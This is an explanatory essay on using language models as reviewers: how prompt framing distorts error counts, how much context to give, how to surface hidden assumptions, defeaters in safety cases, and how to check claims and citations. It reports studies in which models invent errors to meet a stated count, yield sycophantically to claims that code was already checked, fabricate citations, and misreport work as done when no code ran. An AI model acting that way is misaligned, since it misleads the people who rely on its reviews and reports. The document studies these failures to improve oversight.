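Writing "find five problems" to make a reviewer work harder can go wrong, as Yang (2026) shows in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*. Yang gave six models 123 short passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each. In one version of the prompt, Yang stated that the passage contained exactly two more errors than the annotator had marked, and in another exactly two fewer.

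The two statements gave error counts that differed by four for the same text. The four GPT and Claude models changed the number of errors they reported by 3.28 to 3.74 on average, or 82% to 94% of the difference. When given the higher number, they reported exactly that many errors at least 93% of the time. The two Gemini models changed their counts by only 0.21 and 0.14. However, they reported too few errors under every prompt, so the small change may reflect a tendency to write short lists rather than resistance to suggestion.

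In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when Yang gave no number. When told there were six errors, it listed "theirselves" again, still missed the other three, and made up five more, four of them about spaces before punctuation marks. A low number had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which listed 11 errors in another passage when given no number but only two when told there were two. The misspelling "intesively" was among those it dropped.

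Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find those errors. In a further run on 83 passages, Yang also asked for a corrected text. Stating the true number improved agreement with the annotator's count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for the corrections rose by only 0.04.

Yang stated the numbers as facts, which is slightly different from ordering a reviewer to find five problems. But the order puts the same pressure on the reviewer, and the person giving it usually doesn't know the true number. The reviewer has to invent three problems if the text contains only two, and may stop at five if it contains nine.

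An upper limit is more defensible. When the number was set too low, all six models' lists matched the annotator's marks better than when no number was given, by a rough automatic score that penalises wrong entries more than missed errors. Presumably a model that can list only a few errors picks the ones it rates most likely to be real. The example instructions in Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* allow at most five "nits", or trivial findings, per review. They set a separate standard for important findings, which must concern something that would break the program's behaviour, leak data or breach a policy. Limiting these would be a mistake, because reviews would leave out real errors.

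### Hostile and neutral wording

There is little evidence on whether hostile wording helps. In *IACDM*, a method for developing software with AI, Moreira (2026) argues that a hostile persona works badly because models tend to agree with what they are shown, which softens the persona. Moreira prefers explicit criteria, on the grounds that a model will work through them whatever its disposition. This is plausible, but Moreira didn't test criteria against a hostile persona. The experiment compared 19 sets of criteria over twelve projects and found that each set exposed at least one defect that the other 18 had missed, which supports using varied criteria.

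BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, part of the documentation for a set of AI programming workflows, recommends the opposite approach, in which the reviewer may not approve the work until it has found something wrong. The page says this rule makes reviews more thorough and draws more attention to what is missing, but it gives no measurements. It acknowledges that a reviewer told to find problems will report some that don't exist, and says a person must filter them out.

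Another part of Yang's experiment comes closest to a direct test. In one prompt, Yang asked, "Does this text have any grammatical errors? If yes, list them." In another, Yang stated that the text contained errors and asked the model to find them all. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reported about 0.6 more errors per passage, while the other four models showed no statistically significant change. The lists matched the annotator's marks slightly better for three models and slightly worse for the other three.

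Telling the models that a passage contained errors led two of them to produce somewhat longer lists but didn't consistently improve accuracy. Both prompts were polite, though. Every passage also did contain errors, so the experiment can't show what the assertion does when the text is clean, where it would presumably do the most harm.

A role can change what the reviewer looks for as well as its tone. Song had three models audit two small code libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. When the same model took two different roles, on average about 23% of the findings in the two lists combined appeared on both. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, and one model returned no findings for one library in two of the roles. Still, "look for a way to exploit this" gives the reviewer a task, and it may help for the same reason a checklist does.

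Instructions for an adversarial reviewer don't need to be hostile. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a coding agent that works with a reviewer and a critic of the review. Its prompts call the reviewer a senior software engineer and the review that the critic examines "a fellow engineer's code review". The critic has to say which reported bugs are spurious and which real ones the reviewer missed. Plain wording like this is the better default until somebody shows that abusive prompts help reviewers find more errors.

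### What to show the reviewer

Giving the reviewer material beyond the output can supply missing context, but it can also convey the author's view of the work and lead the reviewer to share it. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked two small open models to look for "code smells", signs of poor design such as a function that has grown too long. When the prompt falsely said that an automatic tool had already passed the code, the models detected far fewer smells. For one kind of smell, both models found none of the real cases.

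The misleading prompts also explicitly told the models to answer "none", so these results combine the effects of persuasion and of following instructions. A person who pastes in "this has already been checked" is applying only persuasive pressure.

Fahad and colleagues then tried a prompt that labelled the user's comment an unverified claim and made the model collect evidence from the code before reaching a verdict. Detection rates rose to between 35% and 63%, depending on the model and the smell. Their tables of detection rates compare this prompt with the misleading ones, not a neutral one, so it's unclear whether the technique finds more smells than leaving out the user's assurance would.

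Giving the reviewer the original task is less risky than giving it an assurance, and sometimes the reviewer needs the task. Suppose the health authority had asked only whether Northside should keep its reminders. The recommendation to all twelve clinics would then go beyond the request, and a reviewer who saw only the paragraph couldn't know that. *Adversarial Review* gives its reviewer the original request word for word, along with a description of the problem the code should fix.

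When Song withheld the request from reviewers from other model families, the F1 score changed by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the Flash increase shrinks to +0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. The differences are too small to justify hiding the task from a reviewer who has to judge whether the work fulfills the request.

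The case for giving the reviewer sources is stronger. Without them, a reviewer can't check whether Northside really recorded 200 missed appointments in January. It may also treat its own ignorance as the author's mistake. Among 1,995 false alarms from reviewers of other model families, Song's keyword search found 136 in which the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because it was unfamiliar. A page of documentation would settle most such cases.

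Extra material can make the review worse, however. In Alharbi's audit, adding the papers' figures to the text lowered the detection rate under the ordinary prompt, from 18% to 14% for one model and from 11% to 6% for the other. It therefore makes sense to attach only the records that bear on particular claims, and to say which claims those are. Authors' names seem to matter less, at least for those two models, which detected errors at about the same rate whether the paper named a famous institution, an obscure one or none.

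The author's reasoning is the riskiest thing to show the reviewer, because it presents the conclusion together with everything that made it look right. BMad Method withholds it, and a fresh session does so automatically. But the reasoning can contain facts that the output leaves out, such as a decision to count only first appointments. A workable compromise is to have the reviewer write its findings from the output, the task and the sources, and then show it the reasoning as a set of claims to check. The reasoning will reveal that some findings were misunderstandings.

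### What a finding should contain

The instructions should require each finding to quote the exact passage, explain why it is wrong or unsupported, and propose a check that would settle the matter. Two findings for the clinic paragraph might look like this.

| Passage | Reason | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| "by 40%, from 200 in January to 150 in June" | A fall of 50 from 200 is 25%. | Recalculate 50 ÷ 200. |
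| "cut missed appointments" | The clinic may have had fewer appointments in June, so fewer people could miss one. | Find the total number of appointments in each month. |

If there were 2,000 appointments in January and 1,500 in June, patients missed 10% of them in both months, and the reminders made no visible difference. The second finding raises only a possibility, but the check makes it easy to confirm or dismiss.

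The quotation guards against findings about things that aren't in the text. Half of the text-only reviews in Alharbi's audit described figures the models had never received, even though the form said to write "not assessable" in that case. The quotation needs its own field, separate from the reason. *HalluPeer* (2026), which tests ways of detecting false statements in peer reviews, found that its detector sometimes blamed a reviewer for an exaggerated claim the reviewer had only quoted from the paper. Anyone skimming a list of findings could make the same mistake.

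Asking a reviewer to explain its verdict can make it reject more correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether correct and faulty programs met their specifications. On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair any fault. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 26.2% to 36.0% with the longest prompt, and two of the models rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain their answers.

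A verdict alone is still of little use to the person who has to act on it. Instead of a repair, the instructions could ask the reviewer to name an input on which the program fails or the line of the specification that it violates. Nearly half of the explanations for the wrong rejections alleged a flaw in the program's logic, often without a testable example, and another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. Both kinds of objection are harder to make when the reviewer has to name an input or a line, but whether this would also reduce the number of wrong rejections is untested.

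The instructions should also say that "no problem found" is an acceptable answer. *Adversarial Review* does this in one line: "If the diff looks correct, say so." (A diff is a list of changes to code.) To keep the reviewer from using this answer to skip the work, it can be asked to list what it checked, such as recalculating the percentage and comparing both counts with the records. The reader then knows what it didn't check, such as whether the other eleven clinics already send reminders.

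## Finding hidden assumptions

To find a hidden assumption, a reviewer rebuilds the argument in full and then tries to break the parts the author never wrote down. Consider this made-up sentence from a software firm's annual report:

> Our developers merge twice as many changes as they did a year ago, so the firm ships twice as much.

Developers merge a change when they accept it into the shared program, and the firm ships it when customers receive it. These are separate events, sometimes months apart, and the sentence gives no reason why doubling one should double the other.

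### Rebuilding the argument

1. State the conclusion in a single sentence, including any quantity.
2. List the premises that the text states.
3. Add whatever else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.
4. Deny each added premise in turn, keep the rest, and see whether the conclusion still follows.
5. Rank the premises that the conclusion needs by how much of it fails without them and how weak their support is.

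The first step involves a choice, because "ships twice as much" could mean the number of releases or the amount of work in them. Suppose the author confirms that it means the amount of work customers receive. The only stated premise is that developers merge twice as many changes.

In the third step, it's tempting to add "if developers merge twice as many changes, the firm ships twice as much". This makes the argument logically valid, but it only restates the leap that the reviewer is meant to examine. Following a change from the developer to the customer gives something easier to test:

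$$\text{work shipped}=\text{changes merged}\times\text{useful work per change}\times\text{share of that work released}$$

Doubling the number of changes doubles the work shipped only if the product of the other two quantities stays the same. Suppose that last year the firm merged 1,000 changes with an average of 10 units of useful work in each and released 90% of that work, or 9,000 units. This year it merges 2,000 changes with an average of 7 units in each and releases 80%, or 11,200 units. The number of changes has doubled, as the premise states, but the firm ships only 24% more work.

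The fourth step is the denial test. It sorts the premises that the argument needs from those that merely sound relevant.

| Candidate premise | Suppose it is false | Does the conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The average change contains as much work as last year | Developers may be splitting the same work into smaller pieces | No |
| The same share of merged work reaches customers | Finished changes may be waiting for testing or a release date | No |
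| Repairs make up no more of the changes than before | A faulty change and its repair count as two merges but deliver one feature | No |
| The firm has as many developers as last year | If "twice as many" means per developer, a firm with half the staff merges no more than before | No |
| Every developer merges twice as many changes | Some may have tripled their count while others stood still | Yes |
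| AI tools caused the increase | The firm merged the changes whatever the cause | Yes |

The last two premises are irrelevant to the conclusion. The premise about AI tools would matter if the conclusion were that the firm should buy more of them. A reviewer who misstates the conclusion will therefore also test the wrong assumptions.

Denying a premise means supposing only that it isn't true, which is weaker than supposing its opposite. To deny that changes are as large as last year, the reviewer needs to suppose that they are smaller, not that they are tiny. An argument that fails the test depends on something nobody has supported, but its conclusion may still be true. Changes could be smaller while a larger share of them is released, and the firm might still ship twice as much.

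A denial often leads directly to a test case, such as `/safedir_backup` for the "/safedir" function.

The numbers above help rank the premises. If only the average size of a change had fallen, from 10 units to 7, the firm would ship 40% more instead of 100%. If only the released share had fallen, from 90% to 80%, it would ship about 78% more. With no evidence for either premise, the reviewer should check the size of changes first. Halving the staff could cancel the whole increase, but the reviewer can check that against the payroll in a minute.

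### Testing the example against real figures

The stated premise is believable. In a study by He and colleagues (July 2026), pull requests reached 2.09 times their baseline. (Developers reject some pull requests, so anyone using such a count as evidence about merges should also check how many they accepted.)

The evidence supports the hidden premises less well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same developers, releases per unit of activity would have fallen to about 46% of their earlier level (1.3/2.8). The fall may well be smaller, since 180% is the top of a range.

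That objection doesn't prove the annual report wrong, because it has its own hidden assumption, which is that each release contains as much work as before. A firm that publishes an update on the first of every month could double the work in each update without releasing more often. The download figures don't prove the report wrong either, because people may not want twice as many programs however much work goes into them.

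The two studies are therefore enough to conclude that the argument is unsupported, but they can't establish how much this firm shipped. The proposed check is to list the features and repairs that customers received in the same three months of both years and compare the work in them. Until someone does that, the author could write: "Our developers merge twice as many changes as they did a year ago. We have not yet measured how much more work reaches customers."

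### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a similar procedure called the key assumptions check. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents as ways to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6*, a manual for staff who challenge military plans, recommends spending an hour or two on the check at the start of a project and repeating it before judgements are final.

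The analysts first write down their current view where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that supports it. Next they ask why each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises that must be true for the view to hold, and note what circumstances or new information would undermine each one.

The last cut is essentially the denial test. The check adds questions about confidence and time, including whether an assumption used to be true but is less so now. That question is useful for the software firm, where counting merged changes may have been a fair measure of output when people typed all the code. A manager who learned to trust the measure then might not notice that it had stopped working.

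A plan with many steps needs a different kind of ranking, because one assumption can support several steps. *RT Handbook v6* describes a method for this called the String of Pearls. Staff list the plan's tasks, write the assumptions behind each, and count how many tasks each assumption appears under. They also separate assumptions whose failure would make a task fail from those whose failure would only put it at risk. Staff have to word each assumption identically every time, since a spreadsheet would count "The enemy changes tactics" and "The enemy adjusts his tactics" as two assumptions.

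In the same method, planners check whether each assumption is valid, meaning likely to be true, and whether planning can continue without it. An unnecessary assumption creates work even when it's true. An assumption that planners need but can't support deserves the most attention, which is roughly the ranking rule from the fifth step above.

All this is sensible, but there's little evidence that it leads to better judgements. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that none of the agencies they looked at routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. It also found little or no evidence that individual techniques prevented the mental errors they were meant to prevent.

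Earlier experiments mostly tested related techniques, with mixed results. One method of testing hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 but had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, a method of comparing rival explanations reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) only in people without a professional background in intelligence work.

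Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished intelligence products. Eighteen made some explicit use of a structured technique, including two that used it only in a box or an appendix. These 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. The difference may be due to the subjects covered or the analysts who chose to use a technique, rather than the technique itself. The reviewers also relied on their own reading to judge quality and didn't measure whether the forecasts came true.

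One CIA paper in the sample relied largely on a key assumptions check. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, set out the evidence for and against each, noted gaps in the evidence, and worked out what would follow if each assumption were wrong. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, rated how much the conclusion depended on it, and recorded dissenting views. Artner and colleagues thought this helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes, but doubted it would suit a senior reader who wanted a single forecast.

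Many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, only listed their assumptions in an opening section and offered no alternative hypotheses. A list like this looks careful and may reassure the reader, but it leaves out the step of supposing that an assumption is false. Someone reviewing a report with an "Assumptions" heading should run the denial test on each listed assumption, then look for others that aren't listed.

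### Defeaters in safety cases

Engineers who have to show that a car or a power station is safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument for a main claim such as "the system is safe". Smaller claims support the main one, and each rests on other claims or on evidence such as test results. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure. *SmartGSN* (2024), a paper on software for managing assurance cases, quotes a broad definition: "any knowledge gap that prevents complete or perfect confidence in the assurance case". Doubt can arise in three places, which the merged-changes argument illustrates.

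| What it attacks | Usual name | Example from the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting defeater | Customers received about as many new features as last year |
| The evidence | Undermining defeater | The count of merged changes includes updates that a program made automatically |
| The step from evidence to claim | Undercutting defeater | The average change has become smaller |

Hidden assumptions mostly appear in the last row. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for inferring the claim from the evidence, without challenging the evidence or showing that the claim is false. A reviewer can find one by describing a situation in which a hidden premise fails.

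Engineers have to answer each defeater with more evidence or a narrower claim, or record it as an open doubt. Finding defeaters takes expertise and imagination, and engineers have to repeat the search when the system changes, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) reported initial results on two systems, where models found both known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen.

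Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two human reviewers had rated 171 defeaters that Viger and colleagues generated with a language model in 2024. The defeaters concerned two real safety cases. One covered adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and the other covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beam.

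Each defeater was supposed to state what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. The reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or broke the rules, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. These parts roughly match the passage and reason that a finding needs, but a defeater doesn't include a proposed check.

A defeater for the accelerator was that the argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of beam. The defeater included the affected claim and the assumption that the monitor would always give timely warning. That is a hidden assumption in the strict sense, because the protection fails if the warning comes late and nothing else detects the loss. The defeater scored 2 for the flaw and the location and 1 for the reason.

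One defeater for the cruise control was that the effectiveness of its radar and machine-learning system was "uncertain" because nobody had analysed how the system worked inside. The flaw scored 1 because it was vague. The location scored 0 because the defeater didn't identify a specific claim, so an engineer could agree with the objection and still not know which line of the safety case to change. The reason, that unexamined workings could hide ways of failing, scored 2.

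Both reviewers gave most of the reasons full marks. For the cruise control, one rated 55 of 75 reasons as specific and reasonable, and the other rated 50. But they agreed poorly on which ones. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each score. The reviewers gave 42 of the 75 reasons the same score, so $p_o$ was 0.56. Because both handed out so many 2s, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 0.57. Kappa was therefore −0.02, no better than rolling suitably weighted dice. Over all three parts and both systems, it ranged from there up to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

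This makes it hard to use the ratings to pick out the good defeaters. The ratings also don't measure precision, because a defeater can be specific and reasonable even if the engineers dealt with the problem years ago. They don't measure the detection rate either, because they cover only the flaws for which the model wrote a defeater.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings, using defeaters on which the two reviewers had agreed. They report an average F1 of 0.84, though the cases on which the reviewers agreed were probably the easier ones. The program may save time by discarding badly written defeaters, but it only predicts what the reviewers would think of the wording.

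According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon (2025) argues that some of this work has changed what "defeater" means. Researchers have counted hazards and failure conditions, such as software bugs or bad weather, as defeaters, although a hazard isn't a flaw in the reasoning. "It might rain" becomes a defeater for a cruise-control case if the argument depends on radar tests run only on dry roads. Anyone asking a model for defeaters should also ask it to name the claim or step each one would undermine, or it may list things that could go wrong with any car.

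### Why models miss assumptions

This is partly because the assumption isn't in the text. A model can compare two numbers it is given, but "the share of merged work that reaches customers hasn't changed" appears nowhere in the firm's sentence. Without the firm's release schedule, even a careful reviewer can only raise the possibility that the share has changed. Song's reviewers, who found planted omissions less often than planted factual errors, may have had the same difficulty.

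A reviewer may also share the author's assumption, for instance if both learned from text in which people treat merged changes as output. It therefore helps to go through every step from merge to customer in order, even those that seem too obvious to mention.

But models can also leave a false premise uncorrected when they have the knowledge to correct it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested this on Minerva-7B, an openly available model trained mainly on Italian and English. They made up a falsehood about each of 25 facts and presented each falsehood to the model in five ways.

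| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Took it for granted | 18 |
| Claimed that most people agreed with it | 4 |
| Cited an invented source for it | 3 |
| Stated it openly as a premise | 3 |
| Built it into a leading question | 1 |

One example of a falsehood taken for granted is the question "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model can answer with just a number, and would have to go beyond the question to correct the geography. When a prompt contained an openly stated falsehood followed by a request for the truth, the model usually gave the right answer. It also got all 20 control questions with true premises right, so it wasn't simply bad at this kind of question.

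The comparison in the table may be confounded. Davide and Collovà write that the question was identical in all five versions, but also that the version with the presupposed falsehood asked about something else, as their London example does. If that example is typical, the versions differed both in how the prompt introduced the falsehood and in whether the question was about it, and the gap between 18 and 3 would combine the two effects. The combination is realistic for a reviewer, because a request to "check the savings from shipping twice as much" both presupposes the doubling and directs attention elsewhere.

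Davide and Collovà also examined Minerva's internal processing. A language model produces a long list of numbers at each stage of processing, and researchers can estimate which words those numbers make most likely. In all 18 cases where a presupposed falsehood misled Minerva, the correct word ranked among the top ten at some point in the later stages but didn't appear in the answer.

They then removed the part of the numbers that corresponded to the false word and let the model answer again. Across all five versions, there were 25 wrong answers in which the correct word had been readable inside the model. The removal corrected 11 of them, while removing a random part of the same size corrected none. It isn't a reliable fix, because it made the answer worse in 3 cases and changed little in others. But at least some of the failures can't have come from a lack of knowledge in the model. Tsui's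 experiments with the word "Wait" also suggested this.

Minerva is a small model, with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the test covered only 25 facts. Its developers don't mention resisting false premises in their published account of its safety training. A stronger model with different training might correct many more false premises, so 18 out of 25 isn't a reliable estimate for the models people now use as reviewers. Facts like "Paris is the capital of France" also aren't much like the assumptions in a business report, which a model can't check against what it learned in training.

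The experiment does support a simple precaution: asking about each premise separately. A reviewer that receives the firm's sentence and the request "Estimate the extra revenue from shipping twice as much" is likely to start multiplying. The person running the review could first ask for a list of what must be true for the doubling to follow, then ask the model about each item in turn, for example: "Is the average change as large as it was a year ago? Use the attached records, and say if they don't contain enough information to tell." They could request the revenue estimate after getting those answers.

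## Checking unverified claims

Once a reviewer has written down a hidden premise, it can check that premise the same way it checks an explicit claim. Checking has four steps.

1. Split the text into claims that someone can check one at a time.
2. Choose which claims to check, according to how much depends on each and how doubtful it is.
3. Fetch evidence from outside the text.
4. Give each claim one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, supported only with a missing qualification, or no evidence found.

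The research organisation METR provides examples of all four verdicts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The rest of the evidence comes from two METR posts from January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a larger set of tasks, and the other post discussed the measure's limitations.

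| Verdict | Made-up claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | METR's January 2026 test has 228 tasks | The announcement gives 228 |
| Contradicted | METR timed people on most of its longest tasks | It has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more |
| Supported only with a missing qualification | Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two hours | This holds for METR's tasks, which are mostly software, but for making coffee in a real kitchen the horizon is about two minutes |
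| No evidence found | GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of 20 hours | In August 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon |

A finding of "no evidence found" is useful only if the reviewer records where it looked, and it doesn't mean that the claim is false. A missing qualification is the easiest problem to overlook, because a reviewer who can only answer "true" or "false" will probably mark the claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 as true. Since every sentence leaves something out, a reasonable rule is to report an omission only if adding the missing words would change what a reader concludes.

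### Splitting without losing the context

Take this made-up passage from a medical report:

> The trial enrolled 400 patients, most of them over 65. Among the younger patients, the drug halved the number of strokes. It had no effect on heart attacks.

Splitting the passage carelessly produces the claim "The drug halved the number of strokes." If the trial found a 10% fall across all patients, a reviewer will mark this claim as contradicted, although the author wrote nothing wrong. Each claim should therefore be rewritten so that it makes sense alone, for example "In the 400-patient trial, the drug halved the number of strokes among patients aged 65 or under." The last sentence of the passage is harder to rewrite because it could refer to the younger patients or to everyone. A reviewer who picks one reading and forgets the other may check something the author never claimed, so the original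 sentence should stay beside the rewritten one.

Readers can overlook an attribution and take the attributed claim as fact. "According to the manufacturer, the battery lasts ten hours" only reports what the manufacturer said, but a reader may come away believing that the battery lasts ten hours. The manufacturer's leaflet can confirm what it said, but someone has to run the battery down to find out how long it lasts.

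Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide a misleading link between claims that are each true. "The council lowered the speed limit in March, and accidents fell by a third" suggests that the lower limit caused the fall, but a reviewer who confirms the date and the fall separately will not check whether it did. After checking each claim, the reviewer should reread the whole sentence and ask what it leads people to believe.

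### Choosing which claims to check

A long report can contain several hundred claims, and few are worth an hour of checking. The denial test identifies the ones the conclusion depends on. Among those, it makes sense to start with exact figures that have no source, claims that something is the first or largest of its kind, claims that something doesn't exist, and anything that may have changed since the author learned it.

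Doubt is a poor guide when the reviewer is a model, since it may share the author's misconceptions or, like Song's reviewers, doubt that a real tool exists because it is unfamiliar. The reviewer should therefore also check some claims at random, including ones that look safe. If $n$ randomly chosen claims from a long text all pass, then with 95% confidence the share of bad claims in the text is no higher than

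$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If every claim in a random sample checks out, the 95% upper confidence limit on the report's error rate is 45% for a sample of 5 claims and 14% for a sample of 20. A few successful checks are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the report is sound.

### Matching the check to the claim

Claims differ in what would settle them, and each kind of check leaves a question open.

| Made-up claim | Check | Question that remains |
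|---|---|---|
| "Smith (2024) found that half the users left within a month." | Open Smith's paper and read the relevant passage | Was Smith right? |
| "Costs rose by 12%, from £50,000 to £56,000." | Redo the calculation | Are the two amounts correct? |
| "This function rejects negative numbers." | Run it on several negative numbers | What happens with inputs nobody tried? |
| "We analysed all 4,000 records." | Compare the sentence with the log of the analysis | Was it a sensible analysis? |

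Models now carry out long pieces of work and then describe them, so it has become more useful to compare a text with the record of what its author did. Anthropic's *Claude Science* documents a desktop program in which Claude writes and runs analysis code for researchers and saves each result with a record of how it was produced. A built-in reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran, and looks for claims that don't match.

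Anthropic says this reviewer checks, for example, whether Claude reported a result as computed when no code ran, stated a value that differs from the one in the file, or skipped a step of the plan. It also looks for citations that don't support their claims and references whose identifier leads to a different article. Each finding includes the claim, the evidence, and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude must then correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply. Users can add their own checks but can't remove or weaken the built-in ones.

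The reviewer doesn't rerun analyses. It can report that a conclusion doesn't follow from the method Claude used, but it doesn't judge whether that method suited the research question. Suppose Claude calculates the average blood pressure of 500 patients, and its code drops 80 of them because their readings are missing. If Claude writes that the average covers 500 patients, the record contradicts the claim. If Claude writes 420, the claim matches the record, but the average could still be badly wrong, for instance if the 80 patients missed their readings because they were the sickest. A person or another reviewer would have to raise that problem.

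### Citations that do not support their sentence

Checking a citation used to mean mainly checking that the work existed. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined a real author's name with a fictitious title, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

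Language models still invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses given by commercial models and by agents that search the web and write long reports were fabricated. People also submit such references in papers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the detection software company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations (about 1.3%) in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The flagged citations needed a manual check, so the share that were fabricated could be lower.

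A real reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, almost every citation led to a real record, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. An audit that checked only whether the references existed would have missed these errors. They are arguably worse than obviously invented references, because a reader who follows the link and finds a real paper is likely to trust the claim.

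The 15.9% depends on a judge model, GLM-5.1, which read only the title and abstract of each cited work. It may have rejected some good citations because the supporting result was in a table later in the paper, and accepted some bad ones because abstracts often omit the conditions under which a result holds. The figure is roughly in line with an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, also described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, which tested whether the cited page supported the claim. Accuracy on that benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

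A citation is usable only if the cited work exists and supports the claim. If 3–13% of a system's references were invented and 15.9% of the rest didn't support their claims, only 73 to 82 of every 100 citations would be usable. The two rates come from different systems, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for any product. Software can do much of the checking for existence by looking up identifiers. To check support, the reviewer has to fetch the cited work and read the passage. Its instructions should require this, because a model can otherwise answer from a vague memory of the paper.

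Recognising that evidence supports a claim also takes more than matching words. *Fact or Fiction*, a paper on automatically checking scientific claims, includes an example in which the claim is about heart injury and the evidence is about troponin, a protein in heart muscle. Connecting them requires knowing that raised troponin is a sign of heart injury. The direction of the result also matters, because changing "higher" to "lower" in the evidence would make it refute the claim.

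### Automatic fact-checkers

The standard automatic procedure dates from 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues published *FActScore*. They had models write biographies, split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and compared these "atomic facts" with Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{atomic facts supported by the source}}{\text{all atomic facts in the text}}$$

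Human reviewers found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims and about 71% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. An automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. More than 2% of its individual verdicts could still be wrong, because wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones in the average. The score also treats a wrong but unimportant date and a false criminal conviction as equal errors, and it doesn't distinguish claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it doesn't mention.

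Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended this to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their system, SAFE, splits an answer into facts, rewrites each to stand alone, and discards irrelevant ones. It then runs a series of Google searches for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with existing human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human annotators.

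The 76% is how often SAFE was right in a sample of its disagreements with people, not its accuracy across all the facts. It disagreed with people on 28% of the facts and was wrong in about a quarter of the sampled disagreements, so it was probably wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any that both it and the people got wrong. That error rate may be fine for ranking models, but in a report with 300 claims it would mean about 20 wrong verdicts.

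In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model checks its own answer without outside evidence. It drafts the answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them, and then revises. In the better versions, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't simply copy the draft's mistakes. When asked to list people matching a description, such as politicians born in a certain city, the model Llama 65B was right about only 17% of the names it gave, but it answered about 70% of questions about individual names correctly.

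The method cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On biographies, it raised the FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4 while reducing the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Part of the gain therefore came from giving fewer names and facts. The method can recover knowledge the model failed to use in its draft, as Davide and Collovà's separate questions might, but it can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

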